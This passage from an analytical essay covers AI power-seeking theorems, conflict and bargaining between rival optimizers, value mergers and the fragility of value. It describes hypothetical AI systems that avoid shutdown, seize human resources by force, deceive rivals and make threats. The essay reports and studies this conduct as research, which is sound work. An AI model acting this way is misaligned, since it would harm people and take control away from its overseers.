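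These numbers depend on which goals we average over. If the only goal we consider is being shut down, then shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If going left is best for some reward function, we can swap each reward in the left-hand room with its counterpart on the right, and going right becomes best. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right, but some that favour the right have no partner on the left. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that whatever rewards we choose, if we shuffle them among the states in every possible way, going right is best at least as often as going left.

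The same kind of argument applies to shutdown when an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. An agent that shuts down can end up in only one state, while an agent that stays on can end up in any of several. If rewards are random in this example, shutting down is best for about 24 percent of reward functions, going left for 29 percent and going right for 47 percent.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

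The theorem is about agents that pursue their rewards perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems rarely find the best policy, and that in most real tasks an agent can't observe everything. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of shuffling them.

An agent can gain POWER without gaining power over other people. A woman who learns to swim gains POWER because she can reach more places, but nobody else loses any. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone.

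Even a perfect agent may have no use for more POWER. In another of their examples, an agent that goes north can still reach three final states, while one that goes northeast can reach only two of them. North has more POWER, at 3/4 against 2/3. But northeast is the better choice for two-thirds of random goals, because north is a detour unless the agent wants the state that can't be reached from northeast.

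*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is perfect. It relies instead on something close to Flint's retargetability, which is how easily a small change gives a system a new target. Suppose a Pac-Man player can end up with a ghost (and die), an apple or a cherry, and values them at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost comes first in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit comes first in the other four. In general, if we can retarget every setting that leads to death in *n* distinct ways that lead to survival, at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

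A system that makes mistakes can meet this condition, but unfortunately so can one that picks its final state at random. The random system "tends to seek power" only because it is alive in more of the possible final states than it is dead. The condition does exclude a program that walks into the ghost whatever its settings.

What we can retarget also matters. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge, a game full of deadly traps, will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If its settings only assign a value to each of the five available actions, most settings will favour one of the other four, and the player will die. It tends to survive only if its settings concern where it ends up.

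Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the game's first room, so rewards elsewhere can't affect it. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the reward for it is large enough. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world. This step is much less secure than the theorem because, as they acknowledge, reward shapes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal.

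### Recent criticism and a partial defence

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that writers on AI risk conflate claims of very different strength. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

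This is a good objection to arguments that move straight from usefulness to catastrophe. In the region model, it means that the agent might care more about the people's region than about what it could gain elsewhere. Whether a particular AI would care that much depends on its training, which the theorems don't cover. Thorstad is hopeful, partly because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But this is weak evidence, since a model that answers a question well may still act differently when carrying out a task.

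Thorstad's most interesting argument is about how we count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Then either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland's states as one because they are so similar. In the second case, we can't conclude much from shutdown originally being a single state.

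This is the same trick as splitting the bare plot into a thousand outcomes by the number of brambles. It is a serious problem for any argument based on counting states regardless of which differences agents are likely to care about. It is less of a problem for Omohundro's original point, because a machine that wants paperclips makes none while it counts sheep, however many sheep there are.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may well favour keeping their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close some options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

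In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence. He drops the assumption that rewards arrive step by step. His agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and has a utility function over the final outcomes. We know nothing about this function, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting. But he also proves that we can't use power, or any other convergent goal, to rank every set of options. For example, a scholarship and a fishing boat each open up some futures and close off others, and we may not be able to tell which a stranger would choose without knowing what she wants.

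Instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would bring about its favourite, whatever that was. Because instrumental convergence is least informative about agents with ordinary options, the modest behaviour of today's systems offers limited reassurance about agents that could take nearly everything.

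### How much is the other half worth?

How hard agents compete for a resource depends on how much they value getting more once they have some. Suppose two optimizers each hold 50 of 100 units. If an agent's utility is *linear*, every unit is worth the same, and taking the other's half adds 50, as much as it already had. If its utility is *logarithmic*, say log<sub>2</sub> of the number of units it holds, each doubling adds 1, so going from 50 to 100 adds only 1, whereas going from 1 to 50 added 5.6.

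Both agents would still take the other half if it were free, and they would put up with the same amount of waste. If conquest were certain to succeed but destroyed part of the resource, either agent would gain as long as it ended up with more than 50 units.

Agents with linear and logarithmic utility behave differently when they might lose. Suppose the winner of a fight ends up with 99 units and the loser with 1. An agent with linear utility gains from fighting if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. An agent with logarithmic utility needs a chance of about 85 percent.

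Diminishing returns also make an agent's other values matter more in its decisions. Suppose each agent cares about not harming its neighbour as much as it would care about going from 10 units to 50. For the linear agent this is worth 40, less than the 50 it would gain by taking the other half, so it takes it. For the logarithmic agent it is worth 2.3, more than the gain of 1, so it doesn't. Something similar may explain why a professor with a salary doesn't rob banks.

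Some goals need only a fixed amount of resources. If the agent in the bit universe only had to flip two more 0s in the regions it cared about, it would need two units of energy and would have no reason to burn anything else. But an agent that wants to be as sure as possible of a modest result can always use more resources, like the owner who hires a night guard after her chance of getting a house has reached 95 percent.

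In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) tries to limit an agent's influence directly, by rewarding it for its task and penalizing it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. This method worked in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in some cases with the other tasks chosen at random. Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking.

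### Different places and times

In the region model, two agents can conflict even if they care about different places, because an agent can use energy from one region to make changes in another. Distance protects people only if fetching their resources would use up more than it would gain.

Differences in timing can help more. If the owner wants a house for the next 50 years and a charity wants a meadow there in 200, they can both succeed, as long as she leaves the soil in good condition. Impatience also weakens the incentive to seek power. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go left or right, because each room has one entrance and the agent doesn't look any further. A patient agent has more reason to gather resources early, even if it won't need them for centuries.

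### The costs of taking and the gains from trade

Tipler argued that there is plenty for everyone elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can mine the asteroids and also take the Earth, which is safe only if taking it would use more resources than it yields. They doubt that it would, since each square metre of land gets roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. By these figures, burning all the plants and animals would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so the land would be much more useful than the trees to a machine planning for centuries.

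Their reply is weaker if the agent is short of something it needs for both projects. An agent with only one rocket's worth of equipment should use it wherever the return is highest, which may not be where people live and can defend themselves. Any protection this gives people lasts only until the agent can build more equipment.

Trade is a better reason to leave others in place. Suppose a machine can make either 6 bricks or 6 tiles an hour, and a human workshop can make either 1 brick or 3 tiles. The machine is better at both, but it gives up one brick for each tile it makes, while the workshop gives up only a third of a brick. This gives the workshop a *comparative advantage* in tiles. If the workshop makes 3 tiles and trades them for 1.5 bricks, it gets more than the 1 brick it could have made itself. The machine also gains, because it gets the tiles for 1.5 bricks instead of giving up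 3 bricks to make them.

So even a much less capable optimizer can be worth trading with. But this assumes that the only alternative to trade is leaving each other alone, and a powerful machine could also use force. Trade with the workshop saves it 1.5 bricks an hour. If it seized the building and installed a copy of itself, it would make 6. Unless the takeover and the copy take too many resources, it would do better by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion from their model, in which agents cooperate only while cooperation gains them more than taking would. Trade protects the workers best if they have something the machine can't seize or copy, such as knowledge they will share only willingly.

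### When a difference becomes a contest

Different goals lead to a contest only if the agents have a use for some of the same resources and there is too little to satisfy them both. At least one agent must also be able to take what the other has, and expect to gain more by doing so than by trading or looking elsewhere, after allowing for the resources spent and the risk of losing. That agent must also not care enough about the other, or about its own conduct, to hold back.

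The owner and the potter meet the first two conditions but probably not the rest. Neither could seize the clay pit without going to prison, and ordering clay from the next county would be simpler.

Safety is harder to share than a resource like clay. Suppose two optimizers each have everything they need, but either could destroy the other. Each might want to disarm the other to protect what it has, even if it has no use for more.

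Several of these conditions depend on what the agents can do as well as what they want. If the machine becomes easier to copy, or the workers lose the means to defend the building, the machine can go from trading with the workers to attacking them, even though its goals haven't changed.

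## When do rival optimizers fight, and when do they bargain or merge?

Two optimizers that would each gain from a fight can often gain more from a deal. Suppose the owner of the plot and her neighbour both claim a £100,000 strip of land between their gardens. If they go to court, she has a 60 percent chance of winning the whole strip, and each will spend £10,000 on lawyers. On average, she would gain £50,000 and he would gain £30,000. If they instead agree to divide the strip, with 60 percent for her and 40 percent for him, each is £10,000 better off.

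In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states don't always do the same. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, whoever wins, so both would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. We therefore have to explain why they missed a settlement they both preferred. Showing that each side expected to gain from war isn't enough, since the owner would also gain by suing.

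### The bargaining range

Suppose A would win a war with probability *p* and take the whole prize. The war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the prize. A can then expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. A division that gives A the share *x* is better than war for both of them if

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

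These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side's losses from war would be 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is the sum of the two sides' losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Losses are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have a wide range even if they would lose few soldiers.

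The formula assumes linear utilities. Agents with diminishing returns dislike the risk of war as well as the destruction, so there is a wider range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.36 and 0.84, even if war would destroy nothing.

If both sides enjoy gambling, there may be no division of the prize that both would accept over war. Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible example of a leader with such a taste for risk. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, utility is the square of the share, and war again costs each side 0.1. A then wants at least 0.71 of the prize and B wants at least 0.55, which together exceed the whole. But A and B could still draw lots for the prize, with a 60 percent chance for A, and have the same gamble without the cost of war.

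### Secrets and bluffs

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.7 chance. If A won't accept less than 0.5 of the prize and B won't accept less than 0.6, their minimums add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize.

Fearon doesn't think this explains war by itself. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. If A and B disagree, at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, such as the range of a new missile. They could share what they know, agree on the odds and find a division they both prefer to war.

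They may not do so because each side wants the best deal it can get, and lying can help. Suppose A can seize part of the prize, after which B must accept this or fight. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether the damage to B would be 0.1 or 0.3. B will let A take up to 0.7 if it is tough and would suffer the smaller damage, or up to 0.9 if it is soft and would suffer the larger.

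A can safely take 0.7. If it takes 0.9 and B turns out to be tough, there will be a war, from which A can expect only 0.5. But if A thinks there is a three in four chance that B is soft, taking 0.9 is worth

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

So A takes 0.9 and accepts a one in four chance of a war that neither side wants. B can't prevent this by saying it is tough, because it would say the same if it were soft. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

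B's warning is easier to believe if B has to sacrifice or risk something to make it. B could mobilize its army or stake its leaders' reputation on a promise to fight, which it might be unwilling to do if it were soft. But the steps that best show B's resolve also tend to make war more likely.

Sometimes a country can't show its rival how strong it is without losing some of its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But it could hardly explain to Russia how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

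### Showing a rival only what it needs to know

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's analysis to AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities at least equal to ours. The post is part of a 2022 series that Clifton wrote with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni. One reason for optimism is that AI systems may be much better than governments at proving what they know.

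If agents can prove how strong they are, the strongest will, because otherwise others will underestimate them. Silence then suggests weakness, so the next strongest will prove their strength too, and so on until nearly everyone has. But this doesn't work if the proof would expose a vulnerability, as it would have for Japan.

Clifton's answer is *conditional disclosure*, in which an agent reveals its secrets only after the other has committed to a particular agreement. For example, B might show A its army and its secret weapon once A had committed to accept a lottery that matched the true odds of winning a war, and never to use what it learned about the weapon.

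The agents could also send copies of themselves to inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed to make a deal, so neither original would learn how the other's weapon worked. Clifton cites a result, from work with DiGiovanni, that agents able to make such disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available. They can settle on strategies that waste nothing and that neither side would gain by abandoning alone.

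That doesn't guarantee they will choose those strategies, or that disclosure will be practical. The only way to learn how willing a vast AI civilization is to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of it. The disclosed information may also be hard to verify.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Two sides can agree about their odds of winning and still fight. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

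An advantage from striking first can have the same effect between states. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 if both sides attack at once, 0.75 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and that war loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55. No division meets both conditions, so at least one side always has reason to strike first, even though both would prefer a 60–40 division to a war in which they attacked together.

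If striking first changes the odds by only 0.05 either way, a bargaining range from 0.55 to 0.65 remains. Fearon thinks this milder problem is more realistic. Europe's leaders apparently believed in 1914 that striking first gave a large advantage, but they had been at peace until then with the same weapons.

Shifts in power are probably a more common cause of war. Suppose the prize yields an income of 1 a year forever, and each side values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole prize is worth 10. War costs each side 1. A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year, but an 80 percent chance from next year on.

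Next year B could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, so A will be able to take nine-tenths of the income without provoking one. The tenth left for B is worth 0.9 today. Even if A lets B have all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B, while attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

A would gladly promise to take only four-tenths of the income every year, which would be worth 4 to A and 6 to B, compared with 3 and 5 from war. But once A is stronger, it will have an incentive to demand more, so B attacks. In Fearon's account, the weakening side fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not a later attack.

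A can avoid this war if it can give up some of its future strength or share it with B. The problem seems especially relevant to AI systems that are still improving. If people expect a system will soon be too strong to switch off, its promise to treat them well may not stop them from switching it off now.

### Prizes that can't be divided

Fearon's third possible explanation is that some prizes are indivisible. One dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the throne of Spain, and only one could hold it at a time. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the other two, because the side that gives way can usually accept money or a concession on something else. The two sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

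Powell (2006) argues that even an indivisible prize leaves a bargaining range, meaning settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B draw lots for a holy site, with a 60 percent chance for A. Both prefer this to a war with the same odds, because the draw avoids the losses of war. But if A wins the draw, B gets nothing, and fighting would still give B a 40 percent chance of taking the site, worth 0.3 of the site's value after those losses. The obstacle to a settlement is therefore B's inability to bind itself to accept the result, rather than the indivisibility of the site.

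### Agents that like conflict

All this assumes that each side cares only about its own share and costs. If B is spiteful and values each unit A loses as much as a unit B gains, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.5–0.6. If A feels the same way about B, only a share of exactly 0.6 is left, and both are indifferent between that share and war. Their preferences are then fully opposed, so they have nothing to bargain over and can only play the contest well, as minimax describes.

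AI systems can become spiteful without being designed that way. If developers keep whichever agents score best relative to their opponents, an agent that gives up one point to make its rival lose two has an advantage. Clifton therefore suggests identifying and removing training environments that reward spite.

### Merging two goals

A treaty is only useful if both sides keep it. Two AI systems might avoid the risk of either one breaking a treaty by handing all their resources to a single successor that serves a compromise between their goals. Once the successor controls those resources, neither original system has the means to break the agreement. Alignment writers call this a *merger of goals* or a *values handshake*.

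In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared the choice between bargaining and merging to the one facing two companies. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it is harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company serves its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined aims. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expected AIs to coordinate more easily than people can and on a larger scale.

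The writer Scott Alexander gives the best-known example of a merger. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and one from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip maker would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could instead rewrite themselves as one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

Merging can be better than dividing the universe. Suppose there are 100 tonnes each of two ores. A tonne of the first makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, and a tonne of the second makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI gets 60 tonnes of each ore and the thumbtack AI gets 40, they make 180 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. A merged AI can use all of the first ore for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, and make 200 of each. Separate AIs could do this too by trading ores, but they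 would have to agree on an exchange rate and trust each other to deliver.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual proposal is to give the successor a weighted sum of the two original utility functions:

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>

If both weights are positive, a successor that maximizes this sum will choose a Pareto-optimal plan. If another plan were better for one side and no worse for the other, it would have a higher weighted sum, so the successor would have chosen it.

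Harsanyi's theorem applies when the two parties and their successor all maximize expected utility and agree about probabilities. If the successor respects every preference and indifference the parties share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a similar result for plans, including when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose we plot each plan as a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The successor can also choose between plans at random before it starts, which fills in any dents in the graph's outer edge. We can therefore draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal point with no plans beyond it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which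 the plan at that point has the highest possible score.

### Why 60 percent of the weight can mean all the paperclips

The trouble comes when the edge of the graph is straight. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of ordinary metal, each of which makes one paperclip or one thumbtack, and each AI's utility is the number of its own product. If the successor makes *c* paperclips, it scores

0.6*c* + 0.4(100 − *c*) = 40 + 0.2*c*

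Each extra paperclip raises the score, so the successor makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The thumbtack maker should refuse to merge on these terms. If each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the metal's value in a war, the thumbtack maker could expect 30 thumbtacks from fighting.

| Weight on paperclips | Paperclips with linear utilities | Paperclips with logarithmic utilities |
|---|---|---|
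| 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | Any number from 0 to 100 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 |

With logarithmic utilities, the weights happen to match the shares. With linear utilities, no weight makes the successor choose a 60–40 mix over every other mix. At equal weights it is indifferent between all mixes, so it might choose 60–40 or make only thumbtacks.

One remedy is to hold a lottery over the weights. With probability 0.6 the successor cares only about paperclips, and otherwise it cares only about thumbtacks. Each AI then expects 10 more of its product than it would get from war. This also works for an indivisible prize. If the successor has all the resources before it draws lots, the loser can't go back to fighting.

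The other remedy is to agree on the division and build it into the successor, for example by requiring at least 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. Linear agents like this as much as the lottery, and agents with diminishing returns prefer it. Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge of the graph curves. If we measure each AI's share of the metal as a fraction of the total and subtract a hundredth of the square of that share from its utility, a weight of about 0.501 on paperclips produces the 60–40 mix.

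No current AI systems can merge like this. It is hard to identify a neural network's goals, and harder to average them with another's. Future systems might not need exact utility functions, since they could build a successor together and test whether it made compromises that both accepted. But then they couldn't rely on Harsanyi's theorem to show that no other compromise would have been better for both.

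### Partners with different beliefs

Even if a weighted sum is the right compromise, fixed weights can be wasteful when the parties disagree about the facts. Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 percent chance it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

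If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and so does Bob, because each is 90% confident of winning.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds, it cuts the cake in half whatever colour it sees. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly a third or two-thirds, two options tie, but however the robot chooses between them, either Alice or Bob still expects no more than 20.

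Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal plan must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs. It must also change the parties' priorities as evidence comes in:

current priority of a party = its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the machine has observed

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while cutting it in half scores 20, so the robot gives it all to Alice, as they had agreed.

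Over a long period, a small advantage in prediction can lead to almost complete control. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to what the machine sees each day, and Bob gives it 0.5, the ratio of her priority to his grows by a fifth every day. After 30 days, the ratio is about 237 times what it was at the start. Bob agreed to this because he expected to be the better predictor, but by the end he would probably want to cancel the agreement.

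If the parties have the same beliefs, their priorities never change and the weighted sum stays fixed. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Fearon's rational states, by Harsanyi's argument, would agree once they shared their information. Critch's result therefore matters most for agents that start from different assumptions about the world. If Bob knows something Alice doesn't, she should try to buy the information before betting against him.

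### Paying people not to hurt you

A merger also has to leave each party at least as well off as it would be without one, and a party can exploit this by becoming more dangerous. Suppose A and B always settle in the middle of the bargaining range, which gives A 0.6 of the prize. B then builds a bomb that would raise A's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3. The range for A's share becomes 0.3 to 0.7, and its middle falls to 0.5. B's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5 without B using the bomb. If A builds one too, the middle returns to 0.6, and both have spent resources on bombs for no gain.

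One reply is that A should refuse to give in to threats. If B knows this in advance, it has no reason to build the bomb. Extortion is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining, though. We could call a threat extortion if carrying it out would make no sense except to influence the other side. But this definition could also cover the owner who threatens to sue over the strip of land. Even if her claim is good, she might sue only because she expects her neighbour to settle.

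Clifton discusses *surrogate goals* as a way to limit the harm when extortionists carry out their threats. Designers would make an AI respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. An extortionist could then do just as well by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would be hurt if the bargaining failed. However, the AI may still have to give in to the extortionist's demands.

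Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might change its own utility function to make more convincing promises or threats, or to resist blackmail. For example, it might come to hate giving in so much that blackmailing it would be pointless. This would work only if others could see at least part of its utility function. Such an AGI's goals would depend partly on whom it expected to deal with.

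### Racing to commit first

If commitments are valuable, an optimizer may gain by making them before others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. If both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems could fall into this trap. In his argument, agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, not the past, will threaten others when they expect to gain from it and give in to threats they believe. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, even though they would all benefit from thinking longer first.

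The agents might end up in conflict even if they only want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands too much, but use different definitions of a fair division. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

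Suppose A's utility is its share of a prize, B's is the square root of its own share, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's solution gives A 66.7 percent of the prize. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 61.8 percent and B 38.2 percent. If A insists on Nash's solution and B on Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 104.9 percent, and they fight over the extra 4.9 percent.

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early could lead it to act before it has thought the matter through. He answers the objection that people rarely carry out such threats today by pointing out that people can't bind themselves for life by editing their own code, and that they usually have to worry about their reputation. He was still not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem.

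*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally made a more confident claim. After finding a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, its author claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into a disaster.

Small overlaps are also the easiest case for an idea of Yudkowsky's that Clifton recommends. An agent rejects an unfair demand just often enough that the other side doesn't profit from making it. In the example, B thinks A deserves 61.8 percent but A demands 66.7. If B accepts slightly less than 61.8/66.7 of the time, or about 93 percent, A can expect slightly less than 61.8 percent of the prize and gains nothing by demanding more. They then fail to agree about 7 percent of the time instead of always.

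Clifton also suggests backup commitments, under which agents whose first demands clash move to a second round of bargaining with different rules. But they have to agree on those rules too, and may still be uncertain about each other's commitments in that round. Better ways of proving and enforcing commitments don't remove this uncertainty.

### Can they check each other's goals?

To merge, each side must know roughly what the other wants and could do without a deal. An AI could mislead its rival by showing it fake code or exaggerating how well it would do in a war. Critch notes that Alice has the same incentive to overstate her alternatives so that Bob will accept a higher weight for her.

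If two AIs build their successor together, they need to trust only the successor's code, which both can inspect as they write it, rather than each other's. They can also transfer their resources to it a little at a time, and either can stop if the other falls behind. But they would still need some way to be sure that neither was hiding resources, such as a factory.

Building systems that others can inspect may take a long time, and an AI that stops to do so could fall behind its rivals. The first powerful systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build a trustworthy successor. In that case, Clifton thinks they might be little better than humans at solving the problems Fearon describes.

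Partial progress could even make things worse. If an AI gets better at making credible commitments, its threats also become more credible, so it might make more of them. Clifton therefore proposes a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments overseers should encourage or discourage in early AI systems. An overseer could then stop a system from binding itself to one idea of fairness before it learns what others think is fair.

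## What is left for everyone else when one optimizer prevails?

An optimizer can bargain only if it can resist the others or offer them something. Suppose one optimizer grows so strong that it decides how the future turns out without bargaining with anyone. The others then get its favourite future, however good or bad that is by their standards. If the neighbour wins and keeps the plot as a meadow, the owner loses her house, but she still likes a meadow better than brambles. She would be much worse off if the winner wanted a rubbish dump.

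### A goal with one part missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it comes from goals that inherit human values in detail. He doesn't object to a future full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks a future without human values would most likely be dull.

Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves one thing out of an otherwise complete copy of human values. Without boredom, a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If it valued the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not whether these things really happened, it would just produce the feelings. If it valued discoveries but not conscious experience, it might go on making them with nobody to enjoy them. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would.

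Suppose the owner lets a machine divide £100,000 between floor space and insulation. A large house is no use to her if it's freezing, so she values the result at

√(*s* × *w*)

where *s* and *w* are the thousands of pounds that go on space and warmth. An even split is best, and is worth 50 to her. If the machine's goal mentions only floor space, it will spend nothing on insulation, because every pound spent there is a pound less for space. The result is worth √(100 × 0) = 0.

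How much she loses depends on how the parts of her values combine. If she valued the house at √*s* + √*w*, space would still be worth something in a cold house. The best result would be 14.1, and the machine would give her 10, or 71 percent of it. Yudkowsky's examples are more like the first formula, because in them the rest is worth little when one part is missing.

It also matters whether the machine has some other use for what its goal leaves out. A comment on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to. Similarly, the machine might put in some insulation to stop its builders freezing, but it would have no reason to once it could manage without them.

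Yudkowsky argues that our kind of boredom is just one algorithm that evolution happened to give us. Most agents that maximize something would explore until they had found a good option, then spend most of their time repeating it. This is his answer to people who often object that a superintelligent mind would see that endless repetition is pointless. Such an agent might know that humans would find the repetition pointless and still continue.

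Katja Grace has questioned whether real errors are likely to look like this. She argues that we could also call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks human, yet programs trained to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. This is a good point about how machines learn, but those programs draw typical faces. An optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, so it is much more likely to find a rare mistake in the scoring.

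### How small an error can be costly?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this question mathematically. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it act on the world with growing power. They define an *optimizer* as a map, meaning a rule that turns some inputs into an output. The inputs are a goal, a starting probability for each state of the world, and an amount of power. The output is a new set of probabilities, which must meet these conditions:

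- With no power, the probabilities stay as they were.
- More power never lowers the expected value of the goal.
- As power grows without limit, states that score close to the maximum become almost certain, and the expected value approaches the maximum.

The starting probabilities are like the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure. The *Boltzmann optimizer* is one rule that meets the conditions. It multiplies the starting probability of each state *x* by *e*<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup>, where *g*(*x*) is the agent's value for the state and *k* is its power, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This rule resembles the formula MacDermott and colleagues use to predict an agent's actions.

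In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The agent gives the same values except to the crash, which it values at 1. Suppose the crash starts with a 1 percent chance and the other three states with 33 percent each.

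| Power (*k*) | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | Over 99% | 0.00 |

Anyone who judged this agent by its results at a power of 10 would conclude that it was better than leaving the switches to chance.

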